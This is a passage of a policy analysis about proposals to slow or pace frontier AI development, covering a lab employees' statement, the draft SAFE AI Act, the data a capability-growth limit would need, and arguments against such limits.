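Some people inside the laboratories want tools for slowing AI development to exist before they know whether they will need them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that Jack Clark reproduced, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the end of that month, 1,171 people from frontier AI companies had signed it.

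The statement's signatories ask for the ability to slow down, but they don't ask anyone to do so yet. Some individual signatories go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies to coordinate to slow the race, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Google's signatories include Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, a vice-president for AI safety who co-wrote the post about Argon with Popa.

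Google's October finding doesn't undermine the request, because a steady pace of research up to October is compatible with their concern that AI research could soon be automated. The steady pace also suggests that there may still be time to build the tools.

Any agreement on safety rules would also need to specify when they apply. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wants laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors. Read loosely, that condition would already cover Gemini as Sergey Brin describes it. If the condition requires models to build their successors without people, Google's second finding shows that they have not met it.

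### The SAFE AI Act

Three members of the US House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, have proposed giving the government such a tool. They outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. The bill would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states adopt stricter rules, according to a release from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported.

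*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the draft as the first US bill to directly address the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

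Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. That would address two weaknesses in Google's finding: it relies on self-assessment, and new research takes time to show up in released models.

The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even at Google's normal pace, the GCI would rise 1.8 points in that time, three quarters of the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

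### The data that limits would need

Google's published figures would not be enough to enforce any of these ideas.

| Measure | Data it would need | What Google is known to have published |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on growth in capabilities | Scores on a scale that all companies share, including scores for unreleased models | Scores for released models on its own index |
| Limit on inputs | Compute and staff behind each model | That Argon used more compute, but no known amount |
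| Required human oversight | Which decisions people make and how thoroughly they check AI's work | The share of code changes that involved a person, and a rule that people review every change |
| International pacing | All of the above from every major developer, with a way to verify it | One company's assessment of itself |

Even with good scores, whether a company exceeded a limit would depend on the period the regulator chose. Suppose CAISI had limited Google to 0.15 GCI points a month. Argon scored 0.4 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash had a month earlier, which is over the limit. Measured from the trend in April, the rise was 0.9 points in six months, exactly at the limit. Since Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024, the average has been about 0.11 points a month, which is below it. A limit measured over a short period would penalize ordinary jumps between models, but a regulator using a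 long period could miss a real acceleration for many months.

Google now has little reason to keep its internal index low. If a limit on the index could force it to delay a model, Google would have a reason to choose benchmarks on which its models improve slowly. The regulator would therefore have to choose the tests itself.

### The case against limits

Good tests for this purpose may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in a federal framework OpenAI proposed depend on evaluation methods that nobody has developed. The objection is stronger against a limit on growth, which requires comparing models precisely as well as judging whether one of them is dangerous.

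Limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A Lawfare article argues that early regulation of a new technology favors established companies, which can best afford to comply, and deprives the public of the innovations newcomers would have made. A limit on the rate of growth would protect the leaders even more directly. If the leader scores 3.3, a challenger scores 2.3 and neither may gain more than 0.1 points a month, the challenger can never catch up unless the leader slows down. Exempting weaker models would solve this, but it would let challengers accelerate freely until they were close to the frontier.

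A single score doesn't distinguish useful gains from dangerous ones, either. A model that became much better at medical research could exceed the limit, while one that improved only at cyberattacks could stay within it. And if the rules applied only to American companies, developers elsewhere could use the time to overtake them, which is why the employees asked for an international effort.

Opponents can also cite Google's finding, because it suggests that at least one leading company has no acceleration to restrain. But a limit set well above the current pace would put little burden on such a company until its research sped up. The stronger objection is that Anthropic's pace may already have doubled. A common limit generous enough for Anthropic would then not restrain Google until its research sped up greatly, while a stricter one would force Anthropic to slow down at once.

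Regulators could start by requiring companies to report their compute, staffing and scores for unreleased models. Outside auditors could check some of this information. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reporting would slow nobody down and would show whether a limit was workable. However, if Congress waited for the reports to show an acceleration before passing a limit, an 18-month delay like the one in the SAFE AI Act would add to the time the acceleration took to appear in the scores.
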